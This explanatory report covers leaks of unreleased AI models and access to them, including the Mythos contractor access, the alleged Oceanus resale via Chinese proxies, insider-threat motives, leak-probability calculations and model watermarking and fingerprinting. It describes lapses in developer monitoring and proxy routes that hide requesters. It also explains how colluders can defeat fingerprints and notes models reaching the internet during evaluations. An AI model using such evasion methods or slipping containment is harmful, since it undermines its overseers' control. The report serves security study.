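This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, although the Next Web article does not connect the two. April 7 to April 21 is exactly two weeks. Both accounts involve contractors at an outside supplier, and a call from a Bloomberg reporter would count as an outside tip. The route was open for longer, which also fits the claim that the group could use other unreleased models.

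Bloomberg's source described one contractor in the group, while Anthropic described several, at more than one vendor. Other members may also have done contract work, or Anthropic may have found more people once it started looking. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but attributed this to Bloomberg's article, so the claim may already have been out of date.

If it was the same incident, the group used Mythos for about a hundred times as long as the Sora page stayed online, and Anthropic did not discover the access on its own. A model posted on a public website attracts attention within minutes, but a few people quietly using one to build web pages are harder to spot, especially when the developer mainly looks for dangerous requests.

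Anthropic was also monitoring its models less closely than it had believed. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where people rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers.

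The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors had no checks strict enough to keep out someone who wanted to build such a weapon. Anthropic now thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026. Glasswing's partners were large, carefully chosen organizations, but Mythos leaked through Anthropic's own suppliers. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE in April that the controlled release failed "at its weakest link before the model's capabilities were ever the issue".

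According to The Next Web, the contractors' misuse happened on the same platforms, where Mythos ran without the biological filters. It isn't clear whether the missing logs also helped the contractors avoid notice.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during those 11 months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest from people deliberately testing for harmful answers. Employees read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic also reviewed logs of the contractors' conversations with Mythos and considered the risk low.

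### The Oceanus reports

On June 3, 2026, model watchers noticed the name "claude-oceanus-v1-p" in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for API developers. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic started red teaming new Mythos models first results* (2026) reported that red teamers had received access around the same day. According to the article, Oceanus was apparently the next model in the Mythos line, and its release was expected in the second half of June.

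Cyber Security News' *Anthropic's Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (2026) reported that within hours, an unidentified person had allegedly resold access through a China-based proxy service for $16 per million input tokens. Proxy services pass their customers' requests to the developer through other people's accounts. Anthropic then reportedly suspended access for most of the red teamers while it investigated.

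Of these claims, the name's existence has the best support, since the reports give its exact form and say where it appeared. It is also plausible that red teamers had the model, because developers often bring them in shortly before a release. On June 5, several people posted pictures and programs on X that they said Oceanus or a new Mythos model had made. However, nobody can tell from a picture which model made it, and a genuine one could have come from a tester as easily as from a proxy's customer.

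The resale claim has much less support. Cyber Security News named no source, and its timing is inconsistent. It first says that distribution was compromised before the evaluation formally began, but later puts the resale after red teamers had received the model. TestingCatalog did not mention a resale. Even a genuine advertisement would be weak evidence, because once the name was public, anyone could offer "Oceanus" and supply a cheaper model.

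The claim that Anthropic suspended testing has the weakest support, because it depends on the same article, which says only that Anthropic "reportedly" did so. On June 9, six days after the name Oceanus appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Anthropic has not confirmed that Oceanus was an early version of either model. If it was, any suspension had little effect on the launch schedule.

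VPNCentral reviewed the claims in early June and found no public statement from Anthropic confirming the resale or the suspension. Anthropic appears not to have confirmed or denied either since then. Its August report covered events up to July 15, and the Next Web article about the report describes the April incident but no resale in June. That omission is slight evidence against the story, though Anthropic withheld parts of the report from the public.

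### What resold access costs

A market for such access already existed, whether or not anyone resold Oceanus. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the proxy services that sell Claude to people in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations". Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, most of whom want a better model than they can get at home.

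Customers usually pay about one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, a discount of 70 to 90 percent. Qian uses a trade phrase, "one fish, three meals", to explain how sellers make money at that price.

Resellers get cheap access by collecting free trial credits, dividing one flat-rate subscription among several customers, or buying quota that other people haven't used. Some of the accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many.

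The second is cheating the customer. Someone who asks for an expensive model can't see where the request goes, so the proxy can send it to a cheaper model and relabel the answer. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany examined 17 proxies and found that this was widespread. On a medical test, what the proxies sold as Gemini 2.5 got 37% of the questions right, compared with almost 84% for the real model.

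The third is the customers' conversations. A proxy can store every request and answer, and records of an AI solving real programming problems are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers said the real profit came from these records and low prices just attracted customers. Qian could not verify how often operators sell the records or who buys them.

Banning accounts does little to stop this trade. Different people obtain the accounts, run the proxies and find the customers, so the others can carry on when one is caught. Qian writes that a new proxy can be running within hours of a ban. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes the same problem, with networks of fraudulent accounts spreading their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud services. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a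 live selfie, but according to Qian, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks.

The market extends beyond China. In August, researchers at the security company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models on criminal forums and messaging platforms, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). The operator of one service could read every prompt its customers sent.

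Access to an unreleased model should cost more than access through an ordinary Claude account. Ordinary accounts are plentiful and easy to replace, but only a few people have credentials for a model in testing, and a seller may lose them after a day. The reported Oceanus price is consistent with this. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview, which would come to about $3.50 at a resale rate of one yuan per dollar. The reported price for Oceanus was $16, more than four times the resale figure but still below what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

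The $16 price doesn't show that the sale was real. A tester who paid nothing for the model could have made a profit at any price, but a fraudster who knew the market might also have chosen $16.

### What someone else could have done

The Discord group that gained access in April apparently used the model to make websites. Someone with the same access and worse intentions could have spent every night for two weeks using it to find flaws and write exploits, as Anthropic engineers with no security training did in a single night. Cutting off access would have stopped that person from finding more flaws with the model, but any exploit already written would have kept working until someone repaired the software. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, but the group began using the model on the day the program was announced.

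David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China." That doesn't necessarily follow, because one of the forum's members was an insider, and its success is little evidence of how well Anthropic could resist hackers without one. Although there is no public evidence that it happened, a foreign intelligence service could also have recruited a contractor, and what Anthropic later said about hiring at its vendors makes this easier to imagine.

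thezvi thought it unlikely that the contractors had used Mythos for biological weapons and worried far more about distillation. A model trained on Mythos's answers could have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and like leaked weights, it would survive the loss of access. Distillation usually takes a lot of answers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to Cyber Security News. A few hobbyists making websites by hand would not come close to that, but a program can send requests through an API key all day.

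Resale would have added another danger, because when a request comes through a proxy, the developer sees the reseller's account and cannot tell who is asking. Qian points out that a terrorist could plausibly get around a developer's controls the same way as a programmer who only wants help with code. A private group can decide whom to admit, but a reseller has little reason to turn away a paying customer.

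The stakes may also have been lower. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models with similar hacking abilities within six to 12 months, so restricting Mythos could only give defenders a temporary head start. Lindner was unsure how much of the supposed danger was marketing. If the group really only built websites, defenders lost little of that head start.

No attack has been publicly linked to either case. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. They used only the company's less restricted models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable. That is somewhat reassuring, but the report covers only what Anthropic detected, and the company needed a tip to find the contractors in April.

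After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, people who were merely curious had less reason to seek leaked access, since they could legally use a model of the same class. But Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. A leaked credential for Mythos 5 would therefore mainly appeal to people who wanted to do something Fable 5 would block.

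## Why do trusted people leak, and how much does the size of the group matter?

A customer's employee, a group of artists and a few contractors have leaked AI models or access to them, and approved researchers almost certainly leaked others. The table compares these cases but leaves out Llama 3.1 405B because nothing connects that leak to a recipient.

| Case | What leaked | Who had access | Likely motive | Evidence | What the developer relied on |
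|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Weights | Just over 1,000 researchers | Unknown | Leak certain, leaker unknown | License that forbade sharing |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Approved researchers, perhaps thousands | Unknown, possibly belief in openness | Leak certain, leaker unknown | Application form, noncommercial license |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, July 2023 | Weights | Researchers and some other testers | Unknown | Leak certain, leaker unknown | Academic email address, personal license |
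| Miqu, January 2024 | Weights | Staff of a few business customers | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Mistral confirmed the leak but named nobody | Customers' control of their own staff, a watermark |
| Sora, November 2024 | Access | About 300 artists | Protest | Leakers explained themselves in public | Confidentiality terms, power to cut off access |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | Contractors cleared for other models | Curiosity, according to an anonymous source | Live demonstration, later account from Anthropic | Suppliers' vetting, technical limits that had a flaw |
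| "Oceanus", June 2026 | Access, allegedly | Red teamers | Money, if the sale was real | One report without a named source | Unknown |

Only the Sora protesters published their reasons. An anonymous source spoke for the Mythos group, and Mistral described its leaker in one phrase. Nobody has publicly explained the other leaks, so any account of the motives is partly guesswork. Wide press coverage can also make a story look better confirmed than it is. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) both repeat Bloomberg's story and Anthropic's brief statement without independently confirming the story.

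The developers whose model weights leaked had relied mainly on promises. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes Meta as saying it chose a noncommercial license for LLaMA "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A license gives a company grounds to sue, but it can't stop anyone from copying a file.

### Deliberate leaks and accidents

CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected more than 3,000 cases of harm by insiders since 2001. Its guide to the subject, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets. The definition includes contractors and business partners, so the recipients of an unreleased model are insiders too.

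The guide divides insiders into malicious and unintentional. According to the Software Engineering Institute, CERT's parent organization, unintentional insiders cause harm, or make serious harm much more likely, without malicious intent and without realizing it. Many AI leakers fit neither description well. Uploading a 44-gigabyte model to a public site is a deliberate act, but a person who does it out of enthusiasm may not wish the developer harm.

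In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, Wilder (2017) instead classifies people by whether they meant to disclose a secret. Spies secretly pass it to a foreign power, leakers deliberately make it public, and people who "spill" it disclose it by mistake. By this definition, whoever posted Miqu was a leaker, regardless of how they felt about Mistral. The Mythos group doesn't fit because its members shared access deliberately but kept it among themselves.

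Accidents can happen in several ways. *Our Approach*, from MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, separates negligent insiders from mistaken and outsmarted ones. A negligent tester might ignore the rules and paste an access key into a shared document. A mistaken one might upload the wrong folder, and an outsmarted one might type a password into a fake login page. MITRE warns that calling all of them negligent implies blame and can increase the risk. For example, a tester who expects to be punished for losing a key might not report it, which gives whoever finds the key more time to use it.

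None of the confirmed leaks is known to have begun with a recipient's mistake. Such mistakes could still be common, since a developer can replace a lost key without telling anyone. Training and clear instructions can reduce them, but background checks can do little to prevent them because honest people also lose keys.

### Belief, enthusiasm and curiosity

In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the sociologist Salganik asked Narayanan why anyone would leak the model. Narayanan answered that many people in technology, perhaps most, have strong feelings about open source and consider it an injustice for companies to hoard these models. He said many were also angry at "being denied these cool toys", and he found it hard to tell which motive was stronger. He thought it possible, but less likely, that someone had leaked LLaMA for laughs.

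Anger at being shut out explains the people who downloaded the torrent better than it explains the leaker, who already had the model. Belief in openness is a better guess for the leaker's motive, but that belief alone can't be enough to make someone leak. The *Domus* writer thought all generative AI should be open source and still kept to OpenAI's terms. Biderman's laboratory gives its models away, yet she criticized the leak of LLaMA. If Meta had turned away everyone with such views, it would have lost many capable researchers, nearly all of whom would have kept their word.

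Contracts will stop some people who would otherwise leak on principle, because they keep their promises even to a company they disapprove of. Others will see the promise as part of the injustice. A developer may prevent more of these leaks by explaining why it is holding the model back and when it expects to release it, though nobody has tested this on AI testers.

Enthusiasts should be easier to persuade not to leak, since they have no quarrel with the developer. With a short briefing for everyone who had access to Miqu, the leaker would at least have known what the customer had promised Mistral.

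Wilder's article suggests why enthusiasm can turn into a leak so easily. It says people betray secrets when they have a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. The internet has changed the opportunity most, because someone with a secret no longer has to find a buyer or a journalist. Online audiences also reward leakers with attention, and immature people may feel that what they do online isn't quite real. Wilder was writing about intelligence staff, who risk prison, and it would be unfair to diagnose a Hugging Face user from one upload. But someone with a model file has at least as good an opportunity, since they can reach thousands of strangers in an evening.

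The Mythos group probably acted out of curiosity, since The Next Web described its Discord channel as dedicated to unreleased models. Hobbyists like these would pass most vetting. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking at least criminal records and credit, which can reveal a past fraud or heavy debts but not an interest in unreleased models. The threat of losing a job might deter a curious contractor, but other members of the group had no such job.

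### Grievance and protest

Developers have the most influence over grievances, because they can cause them. Gardner and colleagues write that in many of CERT's cases, insiders became disgruntled after what they saw as injustice or inconsistently enforced rules, and many of them then stole information or sabotaged computer systems. One manufacturer cut a salesperson's pay by $2,500 for neglecting a customer database. The salesperson found a job with a competitor, copied the customer records and resigned by email.

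The guide therefore recommends treating people fairly and supporting them, as well as monitoring and punishing them. The evidence for this is thin and comes from two studies. In one, three researchers rated three cases of deliberate harm and found that the insiders in all three felt unsupported by their organization. In the other, 23 insider-risk specialists answered questions about their own organizations. Each extra point of perceived support on a five-point scale was associated with about one point less misbehavior, also on a five-point scale. This is a strong relationship, but the sample is tiny, and organizations with well-behaved staff may find it easier to treat them well.

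Surprisingly, only one of the three insiders got on badly with co-workers. The other two had fairly good relations with them while betraying the organization. The Sora protest is a more extreme example, because the protesters worked together against OpenAI. A developer that brings testers together may make the program more pleasant, but it also introduces them to people who might share their complaints.

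OpenAI could have addressed some of those complaints with fairer terms, by paying the artists for their work and letting them publish their results, including unflattering ones, without its approval. Neither change would have satisfied artists who objected to how OpenAI had trained the model.

Controls can cause resentment. Another survey cited in the guide found that insider-risk specialists worried that monitoring and restrictions would undermine trust and drive good people away. OpenAI had a good reason to suspend the roughly 280 artists who had not joined the protest, but doing so may have created new grievances.

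### Money

Studies of American spies disagree about how often money is the motive. Taylor and Snow (2010) sorted the motives of Americans who betrayed their country into money, ideology, disgruntlement and ingratiation (the wish to please or impress someone). They found that money was the most common, and that money and disgruntlement were becoming more important. But a Defense Department study summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2008) found that 80% of American spies since 1990 had received no payment, and that apparently none had been paid since 2000. Two thirds had volunteered rather than been recruited. The findings may differ because Taylor and Snow were describing an earlier period.

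CERT's figures also suggest that money problems are not the usual trigger. In its cases, 375 insiders had lost their jobs and 245 had resigned, but only 33 had recently run into financial trouble. Investigators can overlook a private debt more easily than a dismissal, so the true gap may be smaller.

Among AI leaks, only the doubtful Oceanus story involves money. A well-paid contractor has less need to sell access and more to lose, and a credit check may identify someone in financial difficulty. But a tester earning a few thousand dollars could be tempted by a much larger bribe, and a person with no debts can be greedy.

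### From one person to thousands

Narayanan didn't need to know the leaker's motive to think a leak very likely, because thousands of people had access to LLaMA.

Larger groups are more likely to leak, even when each member is very reliable. Suppose each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of n recipients leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of at least one leak.

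| People with access | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% | If p = 0.0245% | If p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 71% | 5% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p for AI testers. The lower values come from research on other kinds of secrets. Taylor and Snow estimate that under 0.001% of people with access to classified information ever commit treason.

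The middle value comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examines whether a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. Grimes estimated the yearly chance of a leak per person from three real scandals that insiders exposed. The estimate was about 4 in a million for the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, and 245 in a million, or 0.0245%, for flawed forensic work at the FBI. Grimes deliberately kept these figures low by counting everyone who might have known the secret, including all 30,000 NSA employees. But using only secrets that came out could make the estimates too high.

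AI testers could be more or less likely to leak than these people. They usually face lighter vetting and milder penalties than intelligence staff, and they can post a file anonymously. But the people who exposed the scandals Grimes studied thought they were stopping a serious wrong, and few testers have such a strong reason to speak out. Stable Diffusion leaked within days of reaching just over 1,000 researchers, which would be unsurprising if p were 0.1%. However, estimating p from this program would tend to overestimate it, because the program was chosen because it leaked.

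If p really is 0.1%, a developer that wants to keep the chance of a leak below 5% can admit only 51 people.

### Counting people, not partners

A developer can easily underestimate n by counting organizations instead of people. Suppose it gives a model to 50 partners, and 20 people at each can use it. With n = 50 and p = 0.1%, the formula gives a 5% chance of a leak. But any of the 1,000 people with access could leak the model, so n should be 1,000, which raises the chance to 63%.

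Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to roughly 200. If each had 20 users, 4,000 people would have access, and a 0.1% chance of each person leaking would mean a 98% chance of at least one leak. The real number of users is not public. Many of the partners are security companies experienced at keeping secrets, so 0.1% may be too high for them. The count should also include administrators who never use the model but could copy its file or credentials.

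Suppliers can add far more people to the group than partners do. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rated its models. Even if each person had only a 0.001% chance of leaking, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them would. Gardner and colleagues advise companies to require outside firms, by contract, to vet their staff as strictly as the companies vet their own. This could lower each person's chance of leaking, but with 50,000 people, that chance has to be extremely low to make a leak unlikely.

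### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. People differ, but this hardly changes the overall risk. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recipients have a 0.01% chance of leaking and the other 100 have a 0.91% chance. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one leak is still 63%.

The difference matters a great deal for vetting, though. If the developer could identify and exclude all 100 risky people, the chance would fall from 63% to under 9%. If it caught only half of them, the chance would be 42%. Vetting is worth doing when risky people are few and recognizable, but it achieves much less if nearly everyone has the same small chance of leaking.

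The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but the Sora protesters shared a complaint and talked to one another. If 300 artists each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that two or more would leak would be about 4%. About 20 people took part in the protest, though some may not have been testers.

When recipients share motives, the average chance that a program leaks can be lower than the simple formula gives for the same average p. If half of all programs treat people well, so that p is 0.02%, and half treat them badly, so that p is 0.18%, the average p is still 0.1%. With 1,000 recipients each, the good programs have an 18% chance of a leak and the bad ones 83%. These average about 51%, less than the formula's 63%, because leaks are concentrated in the bad programs, where several people may act. A developer that removes a common grievance lowers p for everyone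 at once, which no check on individuals can do.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long people have access. If p is 0.1% per month, 100 people with access for ten months are as risky as 1,000 people with access for one. Constantin reported that OpenAI plans to let outsiders assess models during training, which would make the length of access matter more. Grimes's model includes time in a similar way. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in how the model handled groups that grow or shrink, so a developer that admits testers in waves should use the corrected version, which adds up the risk as the group changes.

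Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept a secret for a year is as likely to reveal it tomorrow as on the first day. This doesn't match the AI cases well. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked within about a week of reaching researchers, whereas the Sora artists waited about nine months. A large new group may include a few people who from the start intend to share the file, while a grievance takes time to build up.

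The risk from API access ends when the program ends. People who have the weights can leak them for as long as they keep a copy, even after they leave the program or change jobs.

### What nobody has counted

The public cases are a poor sample of all leaks. A torrent on 4chan attracts attention at once, and protesters want to be noticed, but people who sell access or pass a model to a foreign government have reason to keep quiet. Belief, enthusiasm and protest may therefore look more common as motives than they are, and money less common. CERT's collection has a similar bias because it includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

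Nobody outside the developers knows how many recipients have never leaked either. We would need that number, which may be very large, to estimate p, the chance that any one recipient leaks. For example, more than 100 outsiders tested GPT-4o before its launch, and no leak by any of them is publicly known. But even at p = 0.1%, a group of 100 would have no leaks about nine times out of ten, so one program without a known leak is little evidence of how trustworthy its testers were.

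Even a longer clean record leaves the leak rate uncertain. Suppose a developer has given 1,000 people access and none has leaked. At p = 0.3%, that would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule out a rate three times the one in the example. The developer would also have to be sure it had noticed every leak, and Anthropic learned about its contractors only from an outside tip.

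The people who leaked Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 remain unidentified, so it is also not publicly known whether each was carefully chosen and later changed their mind or should never have been given access. Better vetting might have kept out people who should never have had access, but probably not those who changed their minds later.

### Professional evaluators

None of the known leaks came from a government institute or a specialist research group such as METR or Apollo Research. The nearest case is Mythos, because the group's insider reportedly worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. But if Anthropic's later account concerns the same incident, the people involved worked for data-labeling vendors and were much less like METR researchers than the word "evaluator" suggests.

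Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. These incidents were not leaks, but they show that people who specialize in testing models can still fail to contain them.

Specialists have good reasons not to leak. They depend on developers for future access, and a leak could end an organization's work as well as one person's career. A government institute may also be able to vet its staff more strictly than a company can vet hundreds of artists. However, the lack of publicly known leaks by specialists is weak evidence that these reasons matter, because the teams are small. Apollo's group at OpenAI has six people. Even if each had the same 0.1% chance of leaking as everyone else in the example, the chance that anyone on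 the team would leak would be only 0.6%.

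## Can leakers be identified, and can a leak be taken back?

A developer that prepares for leaks can often trace one to a particular person's copy or account. Proving who was responsible is harder, because someone else may have used that copy or account. The developer can take a leak back only if the model stayed on its own servers.

### Links, logs and shared accounts

The simplest way to trace a leak is to give each recipient something different and record who received what. Presser thought Meta had done this with the download link left in the LLaMA torrent. Even if it had, the link would not have proved that the applicant who received it made the torrent, since people forward links and share mailboxes.

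A more careful leaker would have deleted the link, leaving Meta with only the weights to examine, and those probably contained no clue to who leaked them. Di Ferrante found that the leaked weights matched the ones Meta distributed. If the match was exact, Meta had not given each applicant a differently marked copy.

Server logs can narrow the search for a leaker. If 20 people had permission to download a model but only three had done so before it leaked, the developer can set aside the other 17. With API access, the logs show which credential to cancel but not who was using it, since its owner may have shared it or had it stolen.

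A shared account proves even less. Suppose five contractors at a data-labeling company use the same login, and the log shows a 2 a.m. session with a restricted model. Each of the five can truthfully say that four other people had the password. The developer can identify the company, but it needs the company's shift records or door logs to narrow down who it was. With separate logins, the suspects would be one contractor and anyone who could have obtained that contractor's password.

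### Writing a mark into the weights

A developer that gives out weights can hide a watermark in them. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first method for doing this.

The developer first chooses one layer of the model and writes its weights as a list, w. (Uchida and colleagues worked with image classifiers and averaged the weights across the layer's filters, so that reordering the filters would not disturb the mark.) The developer then fills a secret table, X, with random numbers, using one row for each bit of the mark and one column for each weight in w.

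To read bit j, the developer multiplies each weight by the number in the same column of row j and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i)

If y_j is 0.5 or more, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

An unmarked model gives meaningless bits. To write a particular mark, the developer changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces step by step:

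E(w) = E_0(w) + λE_R(w), where E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

E_0 is the ordinary loss, which measures how badly the model performs its task. E_R is large when y_j is far from the chosen bit b_j and close to zero when the two are nearly equal. The number λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much weight training gives the mark relative to the task.

For example, suppose the list has only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and a row of X contains 1, 2 and −1. The total is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so y_j is about 0.40 and the bit is 0. If the developer wants a 1, the extra term pushes the weights in the direction of the row, so the first two rise and the third falls. Once they reach 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, the total is 0.2, y_j is about 0.55, and the bit is 1.

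Uchida and colleagues trained a classifier to carry a 256-bit mark in a layer for which the paper lists 576 weights. The marked classifier got 7.97% of its test images wrong, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. The mark didn't reduce accuracy because many different sets of weights classify images about equally well, and training only had to find one that also contained the mark. When they instead added the mark by changing the weights after training, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time all the bits were correct.

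The mark was also hard to remove by accident. Every bit was still correct after fine-tuning, and also after the researchers set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. When they zeroed 80%, only two bits were wrong. Writing a second mark over the first did more damage, corrupting about 31% of the bits in the smallest layer they tested but only 0.4% in the largest.

These classifiers were tiny by today's standards and classified images 32 pixels wide. A model with 70 billion weights has far more room for a mark, but people also alter such models in more ways. Uchida and colleagues already suggested fine-tuning each copy to carry its own mark, a recipient fingerprint, so the owner could track who had received it.

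### Secret questions

A developer needs the weights to read this kind of mark. It can download them if the file is on a public site, but not if a company quietly runs the leaked model behind its own website, where outsiders see only the model's answers.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the mark in the answers instead. They trained image classifiers to give particular wrong labels to a secret set of inputs. An unmarked classifier is extremely unlikely to make the same mistakes on the whole set. The developer can therefore test a suspicious service by sending it those inputs.

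The owner also has to show that it didn't collect some of the model's mistakes after the fact and call them a watermark. Adi and colleagues used a cryptographic commitment, which lets the owner fix the secret set in advance and reveal it later, but not change it.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to 11 language models. The researchers trained each one to answer certain prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. They made the prompts by jumbling classical Chinese, the Japanese names of Pokémon and random pieces of text, so that no ordinary user would type one by chance. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one data-center processor, and the model still gave the secret answer after fine-tuning.

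Whoever runs the leaked model can block prompts that look like gibberish. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) used natural English prompts with sensible but uncommon answers. These pairs disturbed the model so little that the researchers could fit 24,576 of them into a Llama model with 8 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. Having many pairs is useful because each may work only once. After a developer uses a pair to prove ownership, anyone can recognize the prompt and block it.

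### A code for each recipient

Ten bits are enough to give each of 1,000 recipients a different code, since they allow 2^10 = 1,024 codes. But a code that short would be dangerous to rely on, because about 98% of the possible codes belong to a recipient. Ten random bits read from an unrelated model would almost certainly match someone, and one damaged bit in a real mark would usually lead to the wrong person.

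Longer codes solve both problems. If each of the 1,000 recipients gets a random 64-bit code, the chance that 64 random bits exactly match any of the codes is 1,000/2^64, or about 5 × 10^−17. If the developer allows for damage by accepting a code with up to eight wrong bits, the chance of a false match is still only about 3 in 10 million.

A perfect match in this calculation shows that the leaked file came from the copy sent to, say, recipient 417, but not who leaked it. Recipient 417 may have posted the file, left it on an unlocked laptop or given it to a colleague who posted it. If recipient 417 is a company, there may be dozens of suspects.

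### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who trust each other can collude by comparing their files. The files differ only where their marks differ, so the comparison exposes part of the mark. The recipients can then mix or average their copies to make it harder for the developer to tell who leaked the file.

Two random 64-bit codes differ in about 32 places. If two colluders pick one version or the other at random in each of these places, the mixed code matches each of theirs in about 48 places. An innocent person's code matches it in about 32, but with nearly 1,000 innocent people, there is a 4% chance that at least one reaches 48, which is already too high for a serious accusation. With ten colluders, all ten codes have the same bit in only about one place in 512, so the group could usually change every bit of a 64-bit code.

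Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, dealt with this by biasing the bits. For each place in the code, the developer draws a probability that is usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. If the probability is 2%, ten colluders will all have a 0 in that place about 82% of the time. They then see no difference between their copies there, so they don't know that it holds part of the mark.

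In the remaining cases, someone in the group has a rare 1. If that 1 ends up in the leaked copy, it is strong evidence against everyone who has it. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, describe a scoring system that gives 7 points to each recipient with a 1 in that place and takes a seventh of a point from each recipient with a 0. An innocent person's score therefore averages zero. The developer adds up the scores for all the places where the leaked copy has a 1 and accuses anyone whose total is above a threshold.

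The code has to be long, because a single place rarely gives much evidence about anyone. Tardos's original code needs 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ bits, where c is the number of colluders, ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent person, and the brackets mean rounding up. For ten colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, that is 140,000 bits. Škorić and colleagues showed that about a fifth of this is typically enough. *The Blob* (2020) quotes a still shorter length, (π²/2)c² ln(U/P), where U is the number of recipients and P is the chance of accusing anyone falsely. With 1,000 recipients, ten colluders and P = 0.001, that is about 6,800 bits, more than 100 times as long as the simple 64-bit code.

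Tardos codes came from work on music and film, which have little room for watermarks. Škorić and colleagues estimated that a typical video watermark holds about seven bits per minute, or 840 bits for a two-hour film. Models are much larger, but the marks researchers have put in them are often small, and according to *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), they may hold too few bits for such codes. The paper also criticizes the codes for helping only after a leak, and it proposes marks that stop a model from working if it was made by mixing several copies.

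Nasery and colleagues adapted the idea to secret questions. They put each question-and-answer pair into about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random, so that any small group of colluders would still have some pairs in common. In simulations with 2,048 recipients, they nearly always caught at least one of three colluders once each copy had about 500 pairs. In theory, the number of pairs needed rises very steeply with the number of colluders. Nasery and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, because ten colluders would have to run ten models to answer each question. That is true of colluders who compare answers, but those who average their models' weights end up with a single model that takes no more computing power to run than the original.

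### The newest recipient fingerprints

Averaging is what Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested in November 2026. They cite the LLaMA and Miqu leaks as reasons for giving every customer a differently marked copy. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialized parts, the experts. (It would not have worked on LLaMA or Miqu, which don't have this design.)

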